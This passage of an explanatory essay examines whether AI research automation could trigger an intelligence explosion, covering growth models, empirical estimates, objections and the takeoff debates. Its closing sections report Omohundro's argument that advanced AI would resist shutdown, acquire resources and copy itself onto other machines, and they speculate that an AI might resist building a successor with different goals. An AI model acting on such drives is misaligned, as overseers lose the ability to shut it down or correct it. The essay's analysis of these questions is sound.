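and by the end of the fourth year the chips have doubled in speed infinitely often.

It isn't enough for the rounds to get shorter, because they have to get shorter quickly. If they took a year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total would grow without limit and there would be no singularity. Ord's theorem states the exact requirement. Let $T_n$ be the length of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ the improvement it brings. Growth is singular if and only if

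$$\sum T_n \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}.$$

He calls the condition on the times the *Zeno condition* because, as in Zeno's paradoxes, infinitely many steps have to fit into a finite time. The condition on the improvements, the *boundlessness condition*, is easy to meet. The improvements can even shrink each round, as long as their sum grows without bound. Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other.

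Singular growth need not be fast, and non-singular growth can be faster than anyone could cope with, as two extreme cases from Ord illustrate. In the first, round $n$ takes $1/n$ years and multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. If $A$ starts at 1, it becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. This growth isn't singular, because the times add up to infinity. In the second, round $n$ takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years and adds only $1/n$ to $A$. After four rounds $A$ has barely passed 3, but the growth is singular, and $A$ reaches infinity after about a century.

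Ord regards singular growth as only an approximation, which may fit well for a while, as exponential growth fits a population until it runs short of food. His correction still affects how one reads the evidence. Suppose some measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If growth rates kept rising in that pattern, $A$ would grow roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, which is faster than exponential but finite at every date. In Jones's equation, growth faster than exponential is always singular, so someone relying on it might try to calculate the date of a singularity that this pattern would never produce.

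### How short a round can get

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. Designing a better method for *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. An AI can redesign its own *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds, but the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Ord expects a loop that improves only the scaffold to run out of gains quickly.

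Solomonoff's example changes greatly if no new kind of chip can go from design to use in less than three months. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months as before, but every later doubling also takes 3 months. At the end of year four, when chip speed becomes infinite in the original model, the chips are 32 times as fast as at the start. After that, their speed multiplies by 16 every year.

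Once the generation time reaches its minimum, the growth of capability depends on how much each round adds. Capability rises in a straight line if every round adds the same amount, and exponentially if every round adds the same percentage. Ord finds the exponential version quite plausible, and describes how such an explosion might unfold. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, the generation time falls towards machine speeds, and growth is faster than exponential while that time is falling. Once it stops falling, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Eventually capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

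That ceiling might be far below the best possible intelligence. The AI might lack training data for some skills, reach the limits of neural networks or silicon chips, or have a flaw in its original design that it can't overcome. Ord warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would produce a perfectly rational AI.

On this account, progress accelerates only while the generation time is falling, and how far it can fall limits the total speed-up. For example, suppose a company starts out taking six months to produce each generation, eventually cuts that to one month but can go no lower, and gains the same percentage each time. Progress then levels off at six times its original speed instead of exploding to infinity. Ord points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year.

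### What past research suggests

To find out which side of the line AI is on, one needs to compare $\lambda$ with $\beta$. They are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier. When technology grows at a steady rate, the growth in labour must be exactly making up for the growing difficulty. Writing $g_L$ and $g_A$ for the growth rates of labour and technology, this means that $\lambda g_L = \beta g_A$, so

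$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_L}.$$

If technology has grown faster than the research effort behind it, the ratio is above 1. The exponent, $1+\lambda-\beta$, is above 1 under the same condition, which is that $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. But the two values can differ. For example, $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$ give a ratio of 1.2 and an exponent of 1.1. The literature uses $r$ for both, so it helps to check which one a writer means.

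Eth and Davidson applied this test to AI software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They gathered data on software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, using the number of human researchers as a stand-in for research effort. They found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown. In their model, this means that AI able to do all AI research would set off a *software intelligence explosion*, an intelligence explosion that needs no new chips. Much better systems could follow within months.

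They also expect a jump before any acceleration begins. Soon after AI can do all the research, a company could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today. The jump alone would make progress much faster than it is now, even if $\lambda$ were smaller than $\beta$.

Eth and Davidson consider the objection that training a new generation can take months. They reply that past software improvements have made training runs more efficient, so later runs could get shorter and shorter. The Zeno condition requires runs to keep getting shorter forever, which probably isn't possible, and Ord notes that Eth and Davidson don't claim it is. Their argument supports a period of acceleration better than endless growth.

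The historical data are weak evidence on this question. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, report that earlier estimates put a substantial probability on a ratio above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But they think the data are poor and the models misspecified, and they would prefer targeted experiments. One difficulty is measuring research effort by the number of researchers, because AI companies were also buying far more computing power for experiments. If that computing power contributed a lot to progress, research effort grew faster than the headcount and the true ratio is lower. How far labour can replace computing power is unsettled. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gets opposite answers from two versions of the same model.

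Extrapolating from the history is also difficult, because it covers a human workforce that grew a few times over each year at most, while an explosion would involve a far faster increase in AI researchers. Jones's equation assumes that $\lambda$ stays the same, so the millionth doubling of the staff would help as much as the first. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, the factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes, because someone has to think of a change, make it and test it before the next change can build on it.

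Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully go on at once. Better tools raise this limit. A good simulator would let the factory test many changes side by side, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents does something similar for AI research. If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate of research, which then stays roughly constant.

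Trammell doesn't know which of these is right, and says hardly anyone has studied the question. He still thinks automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion. AIs doing research can start with identical knowledge and read one another's logs, so they may be much easier to coordinate than people. Their skill could increase as well as their number. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see at what size the extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

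### Chips and money

Software is only one of the loops. AI could also design better chips or help build more chip factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the rough odds that each loop would sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops with higher odds probably also have longer generation times. A company can install new software in an afternoon, but a chip factory takes years to build, so chip production may be the slowest loop to get going even though it is the most likely to accelerate.

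The loops can also reinforce one another. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which advances in one field make research in other fields more productive, and in which extra output pays for extra research. In their model, growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, which can happen even if each loop is too weak on its own. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths of the loops add up. If the software loop had a strength of 0.7 and the economic loops 0.4, their combined strength would be 1.1, above the threshold of 1 for explosive growth.

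In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors led to a singularity within six years. The 5% is perhaps the more surprising number, because it means growth could explode even if AI were of little use in most of the economy. The six years deserve the same caution as the 45 months above, because if building chips and factories takes a minimum amount of time, the model must stop being accurate by the time it reaches the singularity.

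### Is the loop strong enough now?

All these estimates concern a future in which AI does the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether the present mixture of people and AI already passes the test. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale for comparing models across many benchmarks. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if

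$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effort gained per index point} \times \text{points gained from efficiency} > 1.$$

The return to research is again the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. They assume that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year and that research effort, counting both staff and computing power, has roughly tripled each year too. That makes the return $\ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$.

To estimate the points gained from efficiency, they looked at how index scores rise with training computation. The slope is about 6.5, so doubling computation adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same. With these two values, each point has to raise research effort by at least $1/6.5 \approx 0.15$, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

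To estimate the actual gain per point, they went back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its coding agent. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI multiplies their output by four. Spread over 16 points, that comes to

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087,$$

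or about 9% per point. Put another way, the loop would sustain itself if 4.5 points were enough to double research effort. A fourfold gain over 16 points is one doubling every 8 points, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Jones's equation with $L = CA$ assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the research labour, but on these figures it raises total research effort by less than 50%.

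Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough, and the fourfold figure is its weakest part. It comes from the staff survey described earlier, which probably overstated the gain. The survey was also about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the distance to Opus 4.8. And it measured people's output, though research also requires computing power. One estimate they cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. By their rule of thumb, an input's influence on research equals its share of the spending, so a fourfold gain in labour would multiply total research effort by only $4^{1/3} \approx 1.6$, or about 3% per point.

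The 15% threshold is uncertain as well. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If efficiency grows tenfold while research effort triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%. The 9% figure would exceed that. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold, the threshold is about 18%. The threshold would also be higher if research effort has been growing faster than they assumed, and there are signs that it has. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Current progress seems to meet the threshold only if a high estimate of algorithmic progress is combined with a survey figure that is probably too high, so Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable.

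The gain per point may not stay below the threshold. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising. If AI multiplied output by only 1.2 over the first ten points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came with the last six, each of those six points would have been worth over 20%, well above the threshold. Nobody has published the figures that would show whether something like this happened. AI companies are in a good position to measure how much more research they get done when they move from one model to the next, which would help answer this.

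Passing the threshold once wouldn't guarantee an explosion either, because the loop might weaken again. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process whose total compute is the sum of what its two parts use, where AI can improve only one of them. As with Amdahl's law, the other part limits the total gain, so progress would look explosive for a time and then stall until AI learned to improve that part too. They think such *growth spurts* are likely, since AI will almost certainly be better at some parts of the work than others.

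Ord goes further and argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Growth can be slow at one stage and much faster later, or the reverse. He would still count a strong loop as evidence for an explosion, but would also want to know how the loop's strength is changing, and how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

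## What are the main objections to fast self-improvement?

Some critics of the intelligence explosion think AI research won't speed itself up at all. Others accept that it might, but deny that the process would go as fast or as far as Good imagined. People often use an argument for the second view to support the first. Slow drug trials, for example, would limit what an AI could do for medicine but wouldn't stop it from designing its successor, whereas a shortage of computing power or good ideas might.

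### Experiments need chips

A company that automated its research staff would have far more ideas but no more chips to test them on. AI companies seem to use most of their research computing power for trying things out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

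How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and computing power, written $\sigma$ (sigma), which measures how easily one can replace the other. A parcel company with ten vans gains almost nothing by hiring a hundred drivers, so the elasticity between vans and drivers is close to zero. Vans and cargo bikes can do much the same work, so the elasticity between them is high, and the company will switch if bikes get cheaper.

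Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for combining two inputs. If $K$ is the computing power available for experiments, $L$ is research labour and $\gamma$ is the weight on computing power, the effective research effort is

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

When $\sigma = 1$ the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. In the table, computing power stays at 1, the two inputs have equal weight, and labour increases.

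| Research labour | Effort if $\sigma = 0.5$ | Effort if $\sigma = 1$ | Effort if $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers would only double the research effort, whereas at an elasticity of 2, a thousand times the labour would multiply it by 266.

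When $\sigma$ is above 1, the loop speeds itself up if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, the same condition as in the last section. When $\sigma$ is below 1, the loop speeds itself up only if ideas get *easier* to find as research goes on. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. That response implies an elasticity of 2.58, so labour could easily replace computing power. But the largest models also grew enormously, so an experiment at close to full size needed more computation each year. A second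 version of the estimate therefore counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computation. The cost of these experiments rose faster than researchers' wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments does not speed up progress.

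The data provide little basis for choosing between the two estimates. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that experiments always used a third as much computing power as training runs. A higher ratio wouldn't matter if it stayed constant, but a changing ratio could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate is sensitive to how they calculated the price of computing power. A different method lowered it to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, with a margin of error that includes 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings "inconclusive".

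People who expect an explosion can reply that AI researchers would need fewer or smaller experiments. If results from runs a thousandth of the full size carried over reliably, a company could run a thousand experiments for the price of one. Human researchers already extrapolate in this way, so the reply works only if AI keeps getting better at it. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, argues that this depends on how much underlying structure the possible designs have. With some structure, a good enough theorist could skip many of the tests, but if each design's performance were an independent random draw, even the most intelligent researcher couldn't work out which one to test.

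Small experiments can mislead, though. An earlier estimate was that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main improvements of that period. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of ten.

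They think most of the missing gain comes from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer. The other was a better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more data. In their experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding level. When they extrapolate to the large training runs of 2023, all the changes they considered give a 3,360-fold gain, and these two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

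If that is right, an AI with a small cluster might test the next invention as important as the Transformer, see only a modest gain and abandon it. A shortage of chips would then delay the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. But this is a long extrapolation from experiments on models with at most 30 million parameters, and it leaves out the reasoning models and reinforcement learning that came later.

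The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time, also suggests that progress on small models needn't be slow. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that contributors have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024, a 32-fold gain. Some of that gain came from using the chips better, which Gundlach and colleagues don't count.

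A severe shortage of computing power would rule out an explosion with a fixed stock of chips, but it wouldn't stop progress. Research would advance about as fast as companies could add chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total has been growing 3.3-fold a year. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity directly, which should be more informative than another regression on company accounts.

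### Good ideas run out

In most fields, each discovery takes more work than the last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty new drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Thorstad's main example is Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in 2020 that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The doubling continued only because the industry put far more labour and money into research.

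These figures show that ideas get harder to find, but Jones's equation already allows for that through $\beta$. Self-improvement speeds up if each improvement adds more than enough research labour to make up for the growing difficulty, which requires $\lambda/\beta$ to be above 1. In the chip industry, which Thorstad uses to illustrate diminishing returns, the ratio was about 5. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes about 21 doublings, and an 18-fold rise in research effort is about four, so chip technology doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. If chips had been doing the research themselves, with twice the capacity doing twice the work, Moore's law would have accelerated, at least until the time needed to build factories limited it.

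Drug research would probably have failed it badly. AI software seems to be in between, with estimates of the ratio so close to 1 that nobody can be sure whether it is above or below 1. So diminishing returns could prevent self-sustaining acceleration in AI, but their existence alone doesn't show that they will.

Cunningham and Shetty describe a version of the problem that is harder to answer. Plenty of good ideas may be left, but AI may be unable to find them. They compare an algorithm to an apple tree, and AI agents to robots that pick apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high branches.

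Suppose the possible improvements to an algorithm are 100 apples on a tree, and an AI agent is a robot that can reach only the lowest 40. Working alone, the robot leaves 60. If people first pick half the apples at every height, the robot takes the 20 low ones that are left, and 30 remain. So agents get further when they start from work that people have already improved. Sending the robot back a second time gains nothing, because it has already picked every apple it can reach. Cunningham and Shetty thought that in March 2026 an agent could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional would in a week to a month. For the same reason, two runs of the agent wouldn't be worth twice as much as one.

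One objection is that each new AI system brings a quick burst of improvements, rather than the permanent increase in the rate of progress that the usual models assume. After each burst, progress returns to the pace that people can sustain. The bursts would be hard to see from outside because companies release new systems so often that overall progress looks smooth.

The results that Cunningham and Shetty collected fit this picture fairly well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on code that trains a small language model. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy had missed all of them, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research. In the nanoGPT speedrun, one AI contribution cut training time by about 1.2% by replacing slow loops with faster library calls, and another cut it by about 0.9%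 by combining two operations on the chip. Muon, a new training method from human researchers, cut it by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

But in AI research, picking apples makes the robot taller. Cunningham and Shetty show that the robot can keep growing without human help if there are enough apples just above its present reach. For example, suppose one extra centimetre of height lets it pick apples that add another 0.9 centimetres. The next batch adds 0.81, and so on, and the robot stops after growing 10 centimetres in all. If the first batch adds 1.1 centimetres instead, each gain is bigger than the last until the apples become sparser higher up. For AI agents, the equivalent condition is that doubling one generation's time horizon leads to more than one doubling in the next.

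Nobody knows how many useful ideas are just slightly too hard for present systems to find. The March 2026 estimate is probably out of date, since GPT-6.2 Astra made what thezvi called a huge jump on OpenAI's own NanoGPT test in November. That jump shows that the model is more capable, but not how much of the improvement came from ideas that earlier AI systems had found.

### Gains might stay narrow

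The self-improvement loop might work but mainly make AI better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop requires gains only in the narrow ones, so an AI could keep getting better at speeding up training code without getting much better at running a hospital.

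Self-improvement could be fast in some skills and slow in others because AI systems learn most easily when they can check their answers. A program can time a piece of code or verify a formal proof in seconds, and the AI can then try again. A negotiator may wait months to find out whether a deal holds, and even then people disagree about whether it was a good one. If training data for skills like negotiation is scarce, more efficient algorithms may not improve them much.

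Algorithmic efficiency can accelerate without broad capability accelerating if the link between them weakens even slightly. In the last section's example with an exponent of 1.1, the growth rate of efficiency rose by about 7% each time efficiency doubled. If the benefit to broad capability from a 1% gain in efficiency shrinks by more than about 7% with each doubling, broad capability won't accelerate.

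Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research isn't sufficient for superintelligence, because broad ability also depends on slow deployment in the real world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A laboratory that automatically improves its benchmark scores could end up with models that are very good at benchmarks but lack broad ability. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that researchers in China who proposed a scale of self-improving systems in September 2026 want a reliable way to tell whether successive models are becoming more capable or just exploiting weaknesses in the tests.

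Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress on narrow tasks may eventually spill over into broad ones. They also find that the link between algorithmic efficiency and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been roughly constant. That finding is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the index combines benchmarks, and most benchmarks consist of tasks with checkable answers. If AI were falling behind on other tasks, the index might not show it.

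But "narrow" may cover a lot. Cunningham and colleagues think it could include large parts of mathematics and all kinds of coding. It is also easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked. An AI could therefore become dangerous in some ways without becoming good at most jobs.

Narrowness could also stop the loop itself, if research needs skills that are hard to check, such as taste. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models AI's effect on a research field as depending on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI research. In its model, better technology lets a company run more AI labour on the same chips and, as a separate effect, reduces the share of tasks that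 only people can do. The tasks complement one another, so extra AI labour can't make up for a missing human skill.

The earlier example of Amdahl's law shows how much the second effect matters. In that example, speeding up 80% of the work could never make the whole more than five times as fast. If only people can do the other 20%, and each doubling of the technology cuts the human share by 29%, two doublings bring that share down to 10% and raise the limit to ten times. If the human share doesn't fall, the limit stays at five however fast the AI becomes. Most of the growth models in the last section assume that AI can already do all the research, so they can't be used to predict whether the human share will fall fast enough.

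### How far can intelligence grow?

Good's argument was about intelligence, but the growth models mostly measure algorithmic efficiency. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the common assumption that we can rank all intelligent beings on one scale. It argues that even the most capable AI will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, which doesn't prove that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. An excellent score on an IQ test also doesn't prove that an AI has broad abilities.

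Thorstad is willing to assume that general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level, but he objects to the numbers used to describe its growth. He discusses the claim that AI has become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, roughly the result of doubling every two years, as chips did. If that is true, he asks what "intelligent" means and whether a machine 33 million times more intelligent would have the powers that people fear.

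The philosopher David Chalmers offered a way round this in 2010, with an argument that doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. It requires some capacity that a system can use to increase that same capacity in its successor, and that improves other abilities as it grows. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate. Chalmers assumed that an increase in this capacity brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design successors. The gains would then continue from one generation to the next until machines were as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

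The argument for an intelligence explosion depends almost entirely on that assumption. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, a system that is 10% better at research may produce a successor that is only 5% better still, and the gains keep shrinking. Thorstad therefore thinks the burden of proof is on those who predict an explosion. Many things grow faster and faster for a while and then level off. A 1960 model fitted to past growth predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but it is a little over eight billion.

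Thorstad argues against an extreme version of the hypothesis. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Growth beyond a thousandfold takes about three days, which is far too short to train a large successor by any method now in use. Thorstad is right to be sceptical of this. But he also suggests that ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to count, since doubling every two years would take twenty years to produce a thousandfold gain. Algorithmic efficiency has been growing faster than that. If it triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, it rises a thousandfold in a little over six years without accelerating.

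Ord also answers the comparison with population. A growth curve that fits for only a short time may still cover a large range of capability if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point. World population grew only two and a half times between 1900 and 1975. People who expect an explosion would be disappointed if research ability levelled off after a similar gain, but not if it first grew ten-thousandfold. Neither Thorstad nor Ord can say where the ceiling is.

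François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, made a different objection in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). In his summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argued that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". A brain works as part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and our environment currently limits us more than our brains do. Most human intelligence is stored in civilisation. Making one brain cleverer would therefore achieve little, and Chollet pointed out that people with extremely high IQs rarely achieve extraordinary things.

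The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found Chollet's essay annoying but thought some of its criticisms were valuable. He answered its remark about exceptional people by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. He also objected to its use of the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Nearly all of those problems are random noise, but an AI needs to do well only on the problems that exist in the world, and those have patterns.

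In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky pointed out that our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, even though bigger brains use a lot of energy. The extra brainpower must have stayed useful enough to justify that energy, or evolution would have stopped adding more. But this comparison also supports Chollet to some extent, because human brains have changed little in the past fifty thousand years, and almost everything we have built in that time came from accumulated culture.

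Chollet's point about culture has less force against present AI systems than against the isolated machine people often imagined in 2017. A language model starts with much of civilisation's written knowledge, and companies connect it to tools, computers and other agents, which they can improve along with the model. The claim that general intelligence doesn't exist has also held up poorly. Most AI systems of 2017 did one kind of task, whereas one model can now write software, translate and help run experiments. It may still lack general intelligence in some strict sense, but recursive self-improvement doesn't require that.

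Chollet's other main claim is that progress is roughly linear. In a separate essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, he says he sees this in his own field and every other field he knows. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expected intelligence to keep growing at a linear pace as civilisation and AI advance. Whether AI progress has been linear depends on how it is measured. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, which is far from linear. But they also assume that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index, so a steady 700-fold gain would appear as a straight line rising 43 points. Chollet's line and Chalmers's curve could therefore describe the same progress, and neither shows how much more an AI with 43 extra points can do in the world.

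### Many companies, many small steps

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could discover how to make an AI improve itself and pull far ahead of everyone else, in weeks or hours rather than years. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations, which companies would copy, buy and sell, so that no single machine would get far ahead of a world full of slightly worse ones. He thought machine intelligence might lead to a world economy that doubled in months or less, but he doubted that so much of the growth could happen in one place.

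In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the related argument that before anyone builds an AI that is very good at improving AI, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it, and companies will use it. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. At today's growth of about 3% a year, a doubling takes more than twenty years, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history.

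Christiano has been right so far about the order of events. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents help with a growing share of AI research, doing some parts well and others badly. Because the change is gradual, people disagree about whether it has begun. CSET reports that some observers see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see people using a new tool.

The evidence on small steps is more mixed. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they could measure, again on a logarithmic scale, to the change from the LSTM to the Transformer. Most of the other improvements each reduced computation by less than a third. That looks more like Yudkowsky's view, in which a few insights matter enormously. But Google researchers invented the Transformer and published it, and Google's competitors built their businesses on it, much as Hanson would have expected. AI companies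 now publish less about their methods, so the next such insight may not spread as quickly.

A gradual start also doesn't guarantee that companies will stay close together. Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. If two companies are three months apart and progress speeds up tenfold, the leader is soon ahead by thirty months of progress at the old rate. The follower might catch up by stealing or copying the leader's methods. Hanson and Christiano therefore give good reasons to expect some warning, but weaker reasons to expect that no company will get far ahead.

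### Factories, power and politics

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science in 2026 that it was "nonsense" to think an AI would start producing better and better AIs by itself. He noted that programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades. He said that for real recursive self-improvement, a system must also improve its own training and hardware and be able to "test it exhaustively in real world settings".

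AI systems have started to do the first of these. Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on its Gemini models, made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, according to Cunningham and Shetty. It also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. Live Science describes another experiment, in which a system called A-Evolve-Training spent four rounds testing ways to train a language model with 30 billion parameters, using each round's results to plan the next. The model's scores improved modestly. People set up both projects, so neither contradicts Bentley's larger point that AI still depends on human expertise.

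His other two conditions are too strict. Software can improve for some time on the hardware a company already owns, as AlphaEvolve's scheduling did. A successor can also help with research before it has been exhaustively tested, because the company can check in its own data centre whether the new system writes faster code or runs better experiments. The company would need much more testing to know whether the system was safe, but it could skip that testing if it was in a hurry.

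In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from the much slower adoption of those products by people and organisations. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to rearrange the whole building and the way people worked in it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades for similar reasons.

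They may well be right about hospitals, courts and schools. But the people who build AI have adopted it much faster, as Anthropic's figures for merged code show, and the loop needs only AI companies to change how they work. It could therefore speed up well before most other workplaces had reorganised around the previous generation of AI. Progress would depend on other industries again once the loop needed more chips and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues think a shortage of power or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, could limit the supply of computing power, though the economic loops described earlier would tend to increase it.

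Politics could slow self-improvement even if fast progress were technically possible. Ord lists several ways, including a limit on how much capability may rise each month, compulsory pauses at certain levels, and bans on some kinds of self-improvement. Any of these could work if governments enforced it on every leading company. A company can also choose to stop part of the work, at least for a few weeks, as OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 showed. But a company that fears its competitors has a strong reason to start again. The AI itself might be reluctant to continue if it couldn't be sure its successor would share its goals.

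## Would an AI want to improve itself?

An AI that does AI research is helping to build its own replacement. The classic theory of AI goals predicts that almost any AI would want a more capable successor, because greater capability helps with almost any aim. But the theory also predicts that an AI would protect its present goals, and it might not know how to give its successor the same ones. Recursive self-improvement might then stall because the AI didn't want to continue, even with plenty of chips and ideas left.

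### The case for improvement

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, guard their goals, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers deliberately counteracted them.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes a robot that wants only to play chess. It can't play while switched off, so it resists anyone who tries to unplug it. More hardware would help it play better, so it breaks into other machines and copies itself. A better algorithm is especially valuable because it improves every future game. Omohundro thought forbidding such changes would be hopeless, because a robot given an aversion to editing its own code could build a separate program to run the improved version.

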